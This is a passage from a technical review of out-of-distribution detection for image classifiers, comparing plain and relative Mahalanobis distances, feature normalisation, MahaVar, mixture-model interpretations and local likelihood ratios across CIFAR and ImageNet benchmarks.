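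A photograph of a street shares lighting, colour and clutter with the training photographs, so it probably varies in the shared directions much as a familiar image does, and those directions add mostly noise to the plain distance. The gain for the digits of MNIST and SVHN is smaller on CIFAR-10 but large on CIFAR-100, so the shared directions may not carry a useful signal even when images look very different from the training set.

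### Do shared directions explain Textures?

For all three known sets, Textures is the far-OOD set where the plain distance does best and the subtraction adds least. This pattern follows from the algebra if pictures of fabric or bark deviate from the training images in both shared and class-separating directions.

The one loss also occurs with ten classes, where the subtraction removes the most. At least 503 of the network's 512 feature directions cancel in that case, compared with at least 413 for 100 classes and at least 313 for 200.

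VIM's results independently support this, because part of its score comes from the directions of least variance. On Textures with ImageNet-200 as the known set, VIM reached 94.61%, against 88.36% for MSP and 86.77% for the relative distance. On the near-OOD set SSB-hard, VIM reached 74.04%, six points below both. Directions in which the training images barely vary therefore seem to help detect textures but not new objects that resemble the known ones, though these may not be exactly the shared directions.

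The loss is too small to prove much. The plain distance's result on Textures had a standard deviation of 1.05 points across the three networks, more than twice the size of the loss. The loss also disappeared when Linderman and colleagues repeated the test after whitening the features, which gives them equal variance in all directions, and rotating them. The plain distance then scored 92.00% on Textures and the relative distance 92.20%.

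Such a transformation does not change an exact Mahalanobis distance, so the difference must come from how directions with almost no variance are handled. In those directions, small numerical errors in the inverse matrix become large errors in the distance. On CIFAR-100 the same step left both distances unchanged to two decimals, so the problem appears to be specific to the ten-class network.

A direct test would score each far-OOD set with the marginal distance alone, but the comparisons above don't include this test. If shared directions explain the result, the marginal distance should do especially well on Textures.

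The evidence from convolutional networks supports a weak version of the claim. Subtracting the background seems to discard some useful information about textures, but the noise it removes matters more, and the net loss is at most half a point. The harm is much clearer on the surgical videos in *OpenMIBOOD*.

### Digits that earlier layers detect easily

One result in the supplement to *RankOOD* looks like strong evidence for the plain distance on far-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and a threshold that catches 95% of the MNIST digits, a version of the plain distance that combines several network layers wrongly flagged 2.83% of the CIFAR-100 images, while the relative distance wrongly flagged 52.05%.

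The advantage comes from the extra layers. The plain distance on the final features alone flagged 71.72%, which is worse than the relative distance. Early layers retain simple properties such as colour and contrast, which presumably make white digits on a black background easy to detect. By the final layer, the network has discarded much of this information because it does not help distinguish the known classes.

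The multi-layer version is poor at almost everything else. At the same 95% detection rate, it flagged 82.57% of familiar images when detecting house numbers, 84.94% for textures and 96.61% for scenes. The relative distance flagged between 51% and 54% on these three tasks. Gram, a detector that uses correlations between features at several layers, is similarly uneven, flagging 20.06% of familiar images for house numbers and 94.67% for scenes.

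An operator who expects inputs as unlike the training data as digits are could run a check on early layers alongside the relative distance. Dropping the background subtraction would not help.

### Rank among 35 methods

The supplement to *RankOOD* (2026) ranks 35 methods by their average results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. They include RankOOD itself, which trains a classifier to put all the classes in a consistent order. Most of the figures match OpenOOD's, so the ranking reuses existing measurements rather than replicating them.

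| Measure | Relative distance | Rank among all 35 | Rank among the 22 post-hoc scores | Plain distance's rank among all 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD AUROC | 84.17% | 7 | 3 | 30 |
| Near-OOD FPR95 | 49.46% | 5 | 1 | 28 |
| Far-OOD AUROC | 87.73% | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Far-OOD FPR95 | 36.87% | 9 | 3 | 27 |

Some of these ranks depend on tiny differences. On near-OOD AUROC, the five best post-hoc scores lie between 83.88% and 84.40%, and MSP is fifth. The far-OOD ranks would probably be lower if the averages included ImageNet-1K, where ASH has its large lead.

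The relative distance ranks higher on FPR95 than on AUROC, most clearly on ImageNet-200. On all five OOD sets there, it has a worse AUROC than MSP but a better FPR95. On Textures, for example, it flags 37.80% of the familiar images when catching 95% of the OOD ones, while MSP flags 44.58%.

MSP must therefore do better at other thresholds. On this network, an operator would choose the relative distance to catch nearly every unfamiliar image, but might prefer MSP if only a few false alarms are tolerable. The two methods differ by less than half a point in FPR95 on SSB-hard and OpenImage-O, so the choice matters little there.

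### Adjusting the covariance for each input

The relative distance depends on two covariance matrices, so better estimates of them might improve it. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that unusual training examples inflate the variance in some directions, so an OOD input that deviates in those directions looks ordinary.

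Their remedy changes the covariance matrix for every new input. They scale each feature vector to length one and find the residual space, which consists of the directions of least variance within classes. If r is the part of the input's feature vector that lies in this space, they replace the tied covariance Σ with Σ − rrᵀ. This lowers the variance along r and leaves the main directions of the training data unchanged.

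They expected the change to make the distance more sensitive to deviations in that direction. The formula for the inverse, which they give in their proof, points to a different effect. The squared distance to a class mean μ becomes

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) + [(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r]² / (1 − p), where p = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Guo and colleagues measured p on ImageNet networks and found it far above 1. The added term is then negative, and the distance shrinks.

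Suppose an input lies ten standard deviations out along one residual direction, where the class mean is zero. That direction contributes 100 to the plain distance, and p is 100. The added term is 100²/(1 − 100), or about −101, so the direction now contributes about −1. For an input five standard deviations out, the contribution also falls to about −1, from 25. The adjustment nearly cancels the deviation, much as the background Gaussian does in a shared direction. If the class mean is not zero in the residual space, part of the distance remains, but it depends mainly on the angle between the input and the mean.

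This similarity may explain why the adjustment helps the plain distance far more than the relative one. Guo and colleagues tested both distances on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 and averaging three runs.

| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 68.78% | 73.30% |
| Plain distance, adjusted | 79.83% | 62.48% |
| Relative distance | 84.71% | 49.96% |
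| Relative distance, adjusted | 85.48% | 44.93% |
| KNN | 85.37% | 48.01% |

The adjusted plain distance remains almost five points below the ordinary relative distance, whose only extra calculation for each input is the second distance. Some of the plain distance's improvement may also come from scaling the features to length one. In a separate test with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the published plain distance had an AUROC of 85.9%. A version using scaled features reached 95.19% before any adjustment, and the complete method reached 96.83%.

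The adjustment raises the relative distance's average AUROC by 0.77 points, matching KNN. It also lowers the average FPR95, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, by five points. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, FPR95 fell from 43.7% to 34.6%, while with CIFAR-100 it fell by about one point.

Even the CIFAR-10 improvement depends on the baseline. Guo and colleagues measured 43.7% for the unadjusted relative distance, but the supplement to *RankOOD* reports 38.89% for the same task. Measured from the lower figure, the gain is about four points instead of nine. Guo and colleagues also tested the adjusted relative distance only on near-OOD sets, so its effect on textures and digits is unknown.

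## ImageNet classifiers built on transformers

The ImageNet results so far come from convolutional networks, where the plain distance performs so badly that the subtraction mostly corrects for its poor performance. On some vision transformers the plain distance already works well, so the subtraction has much less room to improve it.

### Two strong detectors, close together

In 2025 Linderman and colleagues compared the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances on a ViT-B/16 trained with DeiT, a recipe that uses only ImageNet images. On the OpenOOD benchmark, subtracting the background distance raised the average AUROC from 78.97% to 80.03% on the near-OOD sets and from 92.57% to 92.59% on the far-OOD sets. With a ResNet-50, the gains on the same benchmark are about 22 and 12 points, respectively.

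The gap closes because moving from the ResNet-50 to the transformer raises the plain distance's near-OOD average by more than 23 points and the relative distance's by only three.

*MahaVar* reports per-dataset results that allow a comparison with other detectors on a ViT-B. Its figures for the plain distance are within 0.04 points of those above, so the two tests probably used the same published network. The table averages the *MahaVar* results and adds the relative distance from Linderman and colleagues.

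| Score on ViT-B | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 28.64% | 18.68% |
| MSP | 73.56% | 86.03% |
| KNN | 74.38% | 90.07% |
| VIM | 76.96% | 92.71% |
| Plain distance | 78.93% | 92.55% |
| Relative distance | 80.03% | 92.59% |

Both distances beat MSP by at least five points in each column, but neither does so on the ResNet-50. ASH, one of the best post-hoc scores on the ResNet-50, falls far below 50% here, so it usually rates an unfamiliar image as more familiar than an ImageNet image.

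### Nothing has to cancel

ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow up to 999 class-separating directions, more than the 768 features of a ViT-B, so subtracting the background distance need not completely cancel any direction. Each direction keeps a fraction L/(1 + L) of its squared deviation, where L is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance in that direction.

If L were 4 in all 768 directions, the relative distance to a class would be 80% of the squared distance to a point 25% beyond the class mean, minus an amount that depends only on the class. It would rank inputs in nearly the same order as the plain distance. The subtraction would remove little noise and little signal, as it does for the DeiT-trained network.

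However, the count of directions only indicates what may survive the subtraction. If L were 0.05 in most directions, the relative distance would keep 5% of each squared deviation there, so those directions would nearly cancel. Measuring how much this matters requires networks with the same number of features but different training.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers, including eight versions of ViT-B/16. Their main measure is FPR95 with ImageNet images as the positive class, so a lower value means the detector accepts fewer unfamiliar images.

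Results on one near-OOD set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), are reported separately. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein assembled it in 2023 after finding that most of the usual test sets contain objects from ImageNet classes. They removed such images from NINCO by hand, which makes it the more trustworthy of the two near-OOD sets.

| ViT-B/16, by training | Plain distance | Relative distance | Change |
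|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, "augreg" | 31.3% | 35.2% | +3.9 |
| ImageNet-21k, original recipe | 35.6% | 38.3% | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-21k, DeiT III | 52.5% | 47.4% | −5.1 |
| ImageNet-21k, "miil" | 56.2% | 48.6% | −7.6 |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12k | 57.2% | 49.0% | −8.2 |
| ImageNet only, "augreg" | 62.9% | 58.4% | −4.5 |
| ImageNet only, DeiT III | 63.7% | 58.9% | −4.8 |
| ImageNet-21k, "augreg2" | 69.8% | 58.5% | −11.3 |

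All eight networks have 768 features and 1,000 classes, yet the effect of subtracting the background Gaussian ranges from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 11.3. The tie on the DeiT-trained network is consistent with the algebra of K − 1, but that algebra does not guarantee a tie on the other networks.

The "augreg" and "augreg2" networks in the top and bottom rows show this most clearly. Both start from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint and differ only in the learning rate and image augmentations used in fine-tuning. The "augreg2" network classifies ImageNet slightly better (85.1% against 84.5%), but the plain distance accepts more than twice as many NINCO images when applied to it.

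### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If features were Gaussian, the vectors within a class would all have nearly the same length, because unusually large values in some features would offset unusually small values in others. For 768 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the length averages about 27.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

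On most of the networks examined, the lengths of real features vary strongly both within and between classes, with a long tail of extreme values. The exception is the "augreg" network, whose feature lengths are close to what a Gaussian would predict.

The length of a feature vector then affects the score. On SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, short vectors get small plain distances and long vectors get large ones, whether or not the image is familiar. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the vectors of the NINCO images by a constant and leaving the ImageNet vectors unchanged. The detector accepted none of the NINCO images when their vectors were doubled in length, and all of them when the vectors were halved or scaled to zero.

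That result is a serious failure, since a vector of zeros belongs to no class. The likely cause is the tied covariance, which pools in the wide scatter of classes with long vectors and so gives distances that are too small for everything near the origin.

It also explains a weakness of the plain distance. Images that are entirely black or a single colour activate the network very little and produce short vectors. A test counts as failed if the method accepts more than 10% of the images. Out of 17 such synthetic tests, the plain distance failed 5 on a ConvNeXtV2 (a convolutional network), 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP transformer.

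The remedy, which they call Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its own length:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Normalising a vector divides it by its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) and only direction remains. One normalises the training vectors before estimating the class means and covariance, and each new vector before scoring it. This requires no changes to the network and no tuning.

After normalisation, all three networks passed all 17 synthetic tests. The plain Mahalanobis distance improved on 41 of the 44 classifiers, and its average false positive rate over five OpenOOD sets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Two of the three exceptions are "augreg" transformers, whose feature lengths did not need correcting. On NINCO, normalisation raised the false positive rate of the ViT-B/16 version from 31.3% to 35.7%, so it may hurt detection when features are already well behaved.

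### Does the subtraction still help after normalisation?

Müller and Hein also normalised the vectors for the relative distance, and it then improved on the plain distance less often. On NINCO, the relative distance had a lower false positive rate than the plain one on 38 of the 44 networks before normalisation, with one tie, and on 22 after normalisation.

The averages below separate the 28 transformers from the other 16 networks, which are convolutional apart from one MLP-Mixer.

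| Score | NINCO, transformers | NINCO, other networks | Far-OOD sets, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 50.2% | 59.9% | 26.9% |
| Relative distance | 47.1% | 52.7% | 27.2% |
| Plain distance, normalised | 41.3% | 45.8% | 21.6% |
| Relative distance, normalised | 41.8% | 45.6% | 24.8% |

On NINCO, subtracting the background Gaussian without normalisation reduces the share of images wrongly accepted by three percentage points on transformers and seven on the other networks. Normalisation alone reduces it much more, and adding the subtraction gives no further improvement. Over all 44 networks, the normalised plain distance accepts 42.9% of NINCO images and the normalised relative distance 43.2%. Both have an average AUROC of 90.7%, up from 88.1% for the plain distance and 89.7% for the relative distance before normalisation.

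Subtracting the background distance and normalising the vectors probably both correct for vector length. An unusually long vector lies farther from both its class mean and the background mean, so subtracting one distance from the other removes part of the effect of length. Normalisation removes differences in length altogether, so the subtraction then adds little.

Although the wins on NINCO are evenly split overall, they vary with pre-training. Twenty of the 44 networks carry no label for a larger pre-training collection such as ImageNet-21k or CLIP's. On these, the normalised relative distance wins 16 times and accepts 1.8 points fewer NINCO images on average. On the 24 labelled networks, it wins only 6 times and accepts 2.0 points more. The subtraction is therefore still worth trying after normalisation for a network trained on ImageNet alone, but the normalised plain distance is the safer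 choice for one with broad pre-training. This pattern was found after the fact, so it needs a test on other networks.

For far-OOD images, the relative distance beats the plain one after normalisation on only 2 of the 44 networks, both DeiT III transformers trained on ImageNet alone. On transformers, it accepts about three percentage points more of the unfamiliar images than the plain distance does. Normalisation lets the plain distance use the large deviations that far-OOD images produce, and the subtraction in the relative distance discards part of them.

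The 2021 experiments left some doubt because the plain distance beat the relative one on a fine-tuned ViT in only two comparisons. Müller and Hein report five more comparisons with transformers on CIFAR, averaged over near and far sets, and the plain distance did better in all five. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, a ViT-B/32 reached an AUROC of 95.59% with the plain distance and 92.37% with the relative one. The other four gaps are below one point.

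With 10 or 100 classes, most of a transformer's feature directions must cancel in the subtraction, which can discard a strong signal. This mostly cannot happen with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the number of classes seems to matter for transformers chiefly because having more of them limits how much signal is lost.

### Networks not fine-tuned on ImageNet

All 44 networks were ImageNet classifiers. Janiak and colleagues saw the largest gains on networks that had not been fine-tuned. On NINCO, for example, subtracting the background Gaussian made an EVA02 and a ViT, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, perform at least as well as their fine-tuned counterparts.

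The ratio L may explain this. A network without fine-tuning has not learned to separate the 1,000 classes, so L should be low in many directions, even if it is nowhere exactly zero. The relative distance then suppresses those directions almost as much as if the classes shared them.

Janiak and colleagues found that relative Mahalanobis distance did better than plain Mahalanobis distance throughout their NINCO comparison. Müller and Hein's tables contain five exceptions, all ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, four with "augreg" and one with the original recipe. The results may disagree because the studies tested different mixes of networks. Conclusions about whether subtracting the background distance helps clearly depend a lot on which checkpoints a study includes.

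The directions most useful for detection also vary between networks. When Janiak and colleagues added directions one at a time, starting from those with the least variance, the ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k did best with only the half with the least variance. The Wide ResNet from the CIFAR experiments did best with the 76 directions with the most variance. CLIP networks placed unfamiliar images far from the ImageNet data as a whole. For these networks, the background distance is itself a useful detector, so subtracting it discards useful information.

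They also made normalisation adjustable by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β. At β = 0 the vector is unchanged, at β = 1 it has length one, and a negative β stretches long vectors further. The best β differs between networks, but a simple regression on properties of the familiar data, using no unfamiliar images, predicted it well enough to generally beat fixing β at 0 or 1. For the "augreg" transformers, which full normalisation harms, an intermediate power might be a reasonable compromise.

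### MahaVar and the spread of distances across classes

*MahaVar* (May 2026) starts from Mahalanobis++ and adds information that the smallest distance ignores. A familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, so its 1,000 distances vary a lot. An unfamiliar image is more often moderately far from every class. With higher values meaning more unfamiliar, the score is

minₖ MDₖ(ẑ) − α · Varₖ[MDₖ(ẑ)]

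where Var is the variance of the distances over the classes and α is a weight chosen on validation images.

The paper describes the relative distance but does not test it against this score. The algebra suggests that the two corrections have opposite effects. In the coordinates used earlier, where the within-class variance is 1 and u is the input's coordinate, the background distance subtracts u²/(1 + L) in each direction, which is all of u² in a shared direction and little of it where the classes are far apart. If the class means are equally long and the classes equally common, the variance term is 4Lu² per direction, so it subtracts nothing in a shared direction and most where the classes are far apart.

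MahaVar therefore keeps the shared directions, including their noise and signal, and scores an image as more familiar when it points clearly towards some class. An image from an unseen class that falls between the known ones gets only a small increase in this score.

The theory behind the score assumes that the class means have equal length and are equally far apart, which requires at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes. ViT-B features have fewer dimensions than that, and the gain over Mahalanobis++ is indeed smaller on that model.

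| Network | Features | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 87.05% | 88.24% | +1.19 |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 88.29% | 89.49% | +1.20 |
| ViT-B | 768 | 87.90% | 88.20% | +0.30 |

These AUROCs are averages over the five ImageNet test sets. The three networks differ in architecture as well as width, so they cannot establish that width is the cause. The results for the eight ViT-B/16 networks above are another reason for caution.

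On this ViT-B, normalisation alone raised the near-OOD average of the plain distance from 78.93% to 79.85%, about as much as the subtraction did for Linderman and colleagues. It also raised the far-OOD average from 92.55% to 93.27%, where the subtraction added almost nothing. However, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the share of NINCO images accepted rose from 57.77% to 58.32%.

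The MahaVar figures are hard to compare with Müller and Hein's because the MahaVar implementation adds 0.001 to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. The feature vectors have length one, so their squared entries add up to 1 and the variance across 768 directions averages at most 0.0013. Adding 0.001 is therefore a large change relative to the variances themselves. It greatly reduces the weight of the directions in which familiar images vary least, and on some transformers those directions reveal unfamiliar images best.

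## The score as the odds of an unseen class

Ren and colleagues introduced the background Gaussian to correct for features that all classes share. In 2025 Linderman and colleagues derived nearly the same score from a statistical model that computes how likely an input is to come from a class with no training examples. Their derivation gives the background Gaussian a second meaning and makes the score's assumptions explicit enough to relax.

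### A mixture model with room for a new class

A Dirichlet process mixture describes data as a blend of clusters but, unlike most mixture models, doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. It always reserves some probability for a cluster that has produced no data yet, and a parameter α sets how much. With 1,000 training examples and α = 10, the next input belongs to a new cluster with probability 10/1,010, or about 1%, before anyone looks at its features. The probability that it belongs to an existing cluster of 200 examples is 200/1,010, or about 20%.

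In OOD detection the clusters are the known classes, and the labels already assign every training example to one. Only the class of the new input x is unknown. Its features change the odds, because they fit some classes better than others:

weight of known class k: N_k · p_k(x)

weight of a new class: α · p_new(x)

Here N_k is the number of training examples in class k, and p_k(x) is the density the model predicts for that class given those examples. For a class without examples, the model averages over all possible class means, which gives p_new(x).

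### From odds to a score and a threshold

The odds that x comes from a known class are the sum of the known weights divided by the weight of a new class. Dividing both by the average class size N̄ and taking logarithms splits the result into two parts:

log odds = S(x) − log(α/N̄), where S(x) = log Σ_k (N_k/N̄) · p_k(x)/p_new(x)

The logistic function turns log odds into a probability:

P(known class | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(x) − log(α/N̄)))

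The score S(x) contains every term that depends on the input, and log(α/N̄) acts as a threshold. A higher S(x) means a more familiar input, so S(x) has the opposite sign to the relative distance. This form holds for any Dirichlet process mixture, Gaussian or not.

In the two-dimensional example with classes A and B, the background Gaussian is the prediction for a new class. Suppose that α equals the average class size, so a new class starts with the same weight as A or B, and that the training data determine both class means precisely.

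| Input | Relative distance | p_A / p_new | p_B / p_new | Probability of a new class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.25 | 42% |
| (0, 2) | −0.69 | 2.55 | 0.03 | 28% |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 46% |

The probability ranks the inputs in the same order as the relative distance. Changing α changes the probabilities but not the order, so it does not affect the AUROC.

### When the score matches the relative distance

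The match requires Gaussian classes with a tied covariance and class means that also follow a Gaussian. Linderman and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and three further conditions, S(x) is close to minus half the relative distance plus a constant.

Reading the score as odds requires classes of equal size. Otherwise, the log odds for a class with twice the average number of examples include a log 2 term that the relative distance lacks.

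Each class must also have many examples. The mixture model allows for uncertainty about a class mean by widening the class's Gaussian and pulling its centre towards the overall mean. In the first feature of the example, where the within-class variance is 4 and the class means have a variance of 9, five examples per class would raise the predicted variance from 4 to about 4.7, while 500 would raise it by less than 0.01.

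Finally, the class means must be spread widely in every direction compared with the variation within classes. The proof uses the covariance of all the training data as the covariance of the class means, so its prediction for a new class counts within-class variation twice. In the example, this gives the first feature a variance of 13 + 4 = 17 instead of 13.

That last condition fails for any network with at least as many features as classes, because such a network has shared directions, in which all the variation is within classes. It fails on both CIFAR benchmarks, where the ResNet-18 has 512 features.

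The relative distance still matches the odds of an unseen class because the background covariance Σ₀ equals Σ + B, where Σ is the shared within-class covariance and B is the covariance of the class means. If the model uses B as the spread of the class means, its prediction for a new class is exactly the background Gaussian. Linderman and colleagues made this choice on CIFAR, and the tied mixture and the relative distance had AUROCs within 0.01 points of each other on all four averages.

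### The leftover log K

Even under ideal conditions, the two scores can differ by up to log K, where K is the number of classes. The relative distance uses only the best-fitting class, while S(x) adds up the evidence for all of them. The difference is close to zero when one class fits far better than the rest, because the sum is then almost equal to its largest term. It reaches log K when all the classes fit equally well, because the sum is then K times that term. Log K is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

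The input (3, 0) has such a tie between two classes, so S(x) gains log 2. Its relative distance exceeds that of (2, 0) by 1.33, but on the same scale the mixture scores differ by only 0.34. Linderman and colleagues consider the sum an advantage, because the relative distance picks one class arbitrarily when several are equally plausible. The sum is a disadvantage, though, when an unseen class lies midway between known ones, because two mediocre matches then count as evidence that the input is familiar.

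On ImageNet the two scores correlate closely. The tied mixture's average near-OOD AUROC was 79.28%, between 78.97% for the plain distance and 80.03% for the relative distance. For this test the researchers used the covariance of all the data as the spread of the class means, which they say worked better. In the coordinates used earlier, the model then subtracts u²/(2 + L) in each direction instead of u²/(1 + L). Even a shared direction keeps half of its squared deviation, so it is unsurprising that the mixture's AUROC falls between those of the two distances.

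By the same algebra, the covariance of the class means should have brought the mixture closer to the relative distance. But the mixture did worse, which suggests that adding up evidence over 1,000 classes may hurt detection, although the paper does not test this separately.

### The background as a forecast

In the original likelihood-ratio argument, the background describes what familiar and unfamiliar inputs have in common. In the mixture model, it is the predicted distribution of inputs from a class nobody has labelled yet. It is wider than any known class because the prediction includes uncertainty about the new class's mean.

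Under this reading, a threshold on the score corresponds to a probability that the input belongs to a new class. An operator who expects new classes to be common can raise α, which raises that probability for every input. The probability is only as accurate as the Gaussian assumptions, and the experiments measure AUROC and classification accuracy but don't check whether 30% of the inputs given a 30% probability of being new are in fact new.

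The forecast also depends on new classes resembling the known ones as a group, an assumption already made in Wang's speaker recognition proof. It may hold when a bird classifier is given a new species, but there is no reason to expect it to hold when a classifier of animals and vehicles is given images of house numbers.

### Do the ImageNet classes share a covariance?

The tied covariance is the easiest assumption to check. Linderman and colleagues took features of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the DeiT-trained ViT-B/16, kept the 128 directions with the most variance, and computed a separate covariance matrix for each class. They then measured how far apart every pair of matrices was with the Förstner–Moonen distance:

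d(Σ₁, Σ₂) = √ Σᵢ (log λᵢ)²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂, the ratios of the second class's variance to the first's along suitably chosen axes. Identical matrices have a distance of zero. If one class had twice the variance of the other in all 128 directions, the distance would be about 7.8.

Covariance matrices estimated from finite samples differ even when the true ones are equal. For comparison, the researchers simulated 1,000 sample covariance matrices from Gaussian classes that shared one true covariance and had the average ImageNet class size. The distances between the real classes were systematically larger than those between the simulated ones, which suggests that the real classes do differ in covariance.

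The comparison assumes Gaussian features, though. Long-tailed features produce noisier covariance estimates, which would raise the distances somewhat even if all classes shared one matrix. Müller and Hein found long tails in the feature lengths of most networks they examined.

A second analysis showed that a class that varies more than average in one direction tends to do so in nearly all directions, so the classes differ in overall spread as well as in shape.

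### Three ways to relax the tied covariance

Estimating each class's covariance independently would bring back the shortage of data that motivated the tied covariance, so Linderman and colleagues use a hierarchical model that draws the class covariances from a common distribution centred on the tied matrix. A class's estimated covariance stays close to the tied matrix when the class has few examples and can differ more from it when there are many.

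A strength parameter controls how tightly the class covariances cluster around the tied matrix. At infinite strength the model becomes the tied one, and at low strength the class covariances are nearly independent. Expectation–maximisation estimates this parameter from the training data in about ten iterations, without any OOD examples.

The full model allows any covariance matrix for each class but has a single strength parameter for all directions. The diagonal model keeps only one variance per direction for each class and learns a separate strength for each direction. It is fitted after rotating the features so that the average within-class covariance has no correlations. The coupled diagonal model adds one scale factor per class, which raises or lowers all of that class's variances together, to capture differences in overall spread.

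In a simulation with two features, ten classes and 20 examples per class, all three beat the relative distance when the class covariances differed strongly. A version of the relative distance with an independent covariance matrix for each class did well only when the classes had enough examples. The conditions were favourable because the simulated outliers came from the model's own distribution of new classes.

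### Gains and losses on real images

The table compares the models with the relative distance on the OpenOOD benchmark, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and the same ViT-B/16 for ImageNet.

| Known set | Group | Relative distance | Full | Diagonal | Coupled diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 89.83% | 90.63% | 89.14% | 88.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 92.42% | 93.50% | 90.86% | 90.70% |
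| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.17% | 79.22% | 79.22% | 78.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 82.97% | 81.20% | 82.88% | 79.29% |
| ImageNet | near | 80.03% | 70.66% | 80.60% | 80.98% |
| ImageNet | far | 92.59% | 86.31% | 90.85% | 90.72% |

Full covariances help only on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class for 512 features. The near-OOD gain of 0.80 points is about three times the standard deviation across training runs. The largest gain is on Textures, where the AUROC rises from 92.20% to 94.35%. Textures was the far-OOD set on which the relative distance did slightly worse than the plain one. When each class has its own covariance, the shared directions no longer cancel exactly, so the score may recover some of the signal that the subtraction discards.

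On CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, fewer than the network has features, every relaxed model does worse than the relative distance on both averages. On ImageNet, the full model loses more than nine points on near-OOD images. It also classifies familiar images less accurately, at 76.78% against 80.41% for the tied covariance. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, and they suspect that a single strength parameter suits high-dimensional matrices badly. When they reduced the number of features, the full model stopped improving at about 128.

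The diagonal models improve near-OOD detection on ImageNet by 0.57 and 0.95 points, but they lose almost two points on far-OOD images and about four points of accuracy. An operator could avoid the loss of accuracy by still using the network's own output for classification.

Most of the coupled model's near-OOD gain comes from SSB-hard, where it adds 1.68 points, against only 0.20 on NINCO.

The gain also depends on whitening and rotating the features, as in the table. This step barely changes the relative distance, but without it the coupled model's near-OOD average on ImageNet falls to 79.48%, below the relative distance. On CIFAR-10, the same step instead lowers the coupled model from 90.06% to 88.30%. These changes are larger than any gain from the diagonal models, so the relative distance remains the safer default unless each class has many times more examples than there are features.

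### A local likelihood ratio without labels

Class-specific covariances still require labelled classes. Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, fit a small Gaussian around an individual training example instead. The method finds the training vector ẑ nearest to the input z, and then the ten training vectors nearest to ẑ. In each feature i, the average squared gap between those ten and ẑ gives a local variance vᵢ, plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The background is a single Gaussian with mean bᵢ and variance wᵢ in each feature, fitted to all the training vectors. Up to a constant, the score is

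½ Σᵢ [ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²/vᵢ + log vᵢ − (zᵢ − bᵢ)²/wᵢ ]

This score has to include the term log vᵢ because it differs between neighbourhoods, whereas under a tied covariance it is constant. Ten neighbours are too few to estimate correlations among 768 features, and a full local matrix with shrinkage did no better than separate variances.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the score on fine distinctions, such as telling unfamiliar bird species from familiar ones. For birds, flowers and food, they treated half of the classes as familiar and averaged the results over five splits. For tissue scans, they treated healthy tissue as familiar and tumour tissue as new. The features came from a ViT-B/16 trained on unlabelled ImageNet images with a method called DINO.

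| Score | Birds | Flowers | Food | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 66.0% | 80.3% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance to automatic clusters | 63.7% | 81.6% | 59.1% | 68.8% |
| Local ratio | 71.3% | 91.8% | 66.4% | 80.2% |
| Local ratio, ImageNet background | 72.7% | 91.5% | 67.9% | 79.1% |

The local ratio improves on the nearest-neighbour distance by 3 to 18 points. The researchers chose every method's settings by its average result on the test images, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. Detection also remains weak, since a threshold that catches 95% of the new bird species flags 82.7% of the familiar birds.

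Removing either the local variances or the background Gaussian generally lowered the AUROC, most clearly on tissue. Removing the background Gaussian never improved a dataset's average AUROC, even though this Gaussian ignores correlations and cannot cancel shared directions exactly.

Fitting the background to ImageNet instead of the familiar images gave similar results (last row) until the researchers fine-tuned the network on the familiar images. The average AUROC then fell to 55.5% on birds and 56.5% on flowers, because fine-tuning had changed the features while the ImageNet Gaussian still described the old ones. An outside background therefore has to be refitted whenever the network changes, while a background from the training data only needs features that the detector already computes.

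Fine-tuning also reduced the benefit of the local ratio. On one split of each dataset, the ratio's average lead over the nearest-neighbour distance shrank from 10.7 points to 2.7. On food, the nearest-neighbour distance overtook it, with 80.5% against 77.2%.

For plainly different inputs, such as pictures of food among tissue scans, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 99.9% and the local ratio 98.3%. Ahmadian and colleagues had expected this drop, because inputs from an entirely different source need not share the background of the training images.

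## Intent queries and text classification

In the 2021 experiments, subtracting the background Gaussian helped most on short typed requests to a digital assistant. It raised AUROC by 16.5 points over the plain Mahalanobis distance when the language model had not yet trained on the task, and lowered it by 0.3 points once the model had. Few later studies of text classification test both distances, so this result has had little independent checking.

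### The CLINC benchmark

A bank's chatbot sorts each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance, and performs the matching action. Users don't know the list, so some of their requests fall outside it. If the classifier assigns such a request to a known intent, the chatbot gives an unrelated answer or performs the wrong action.

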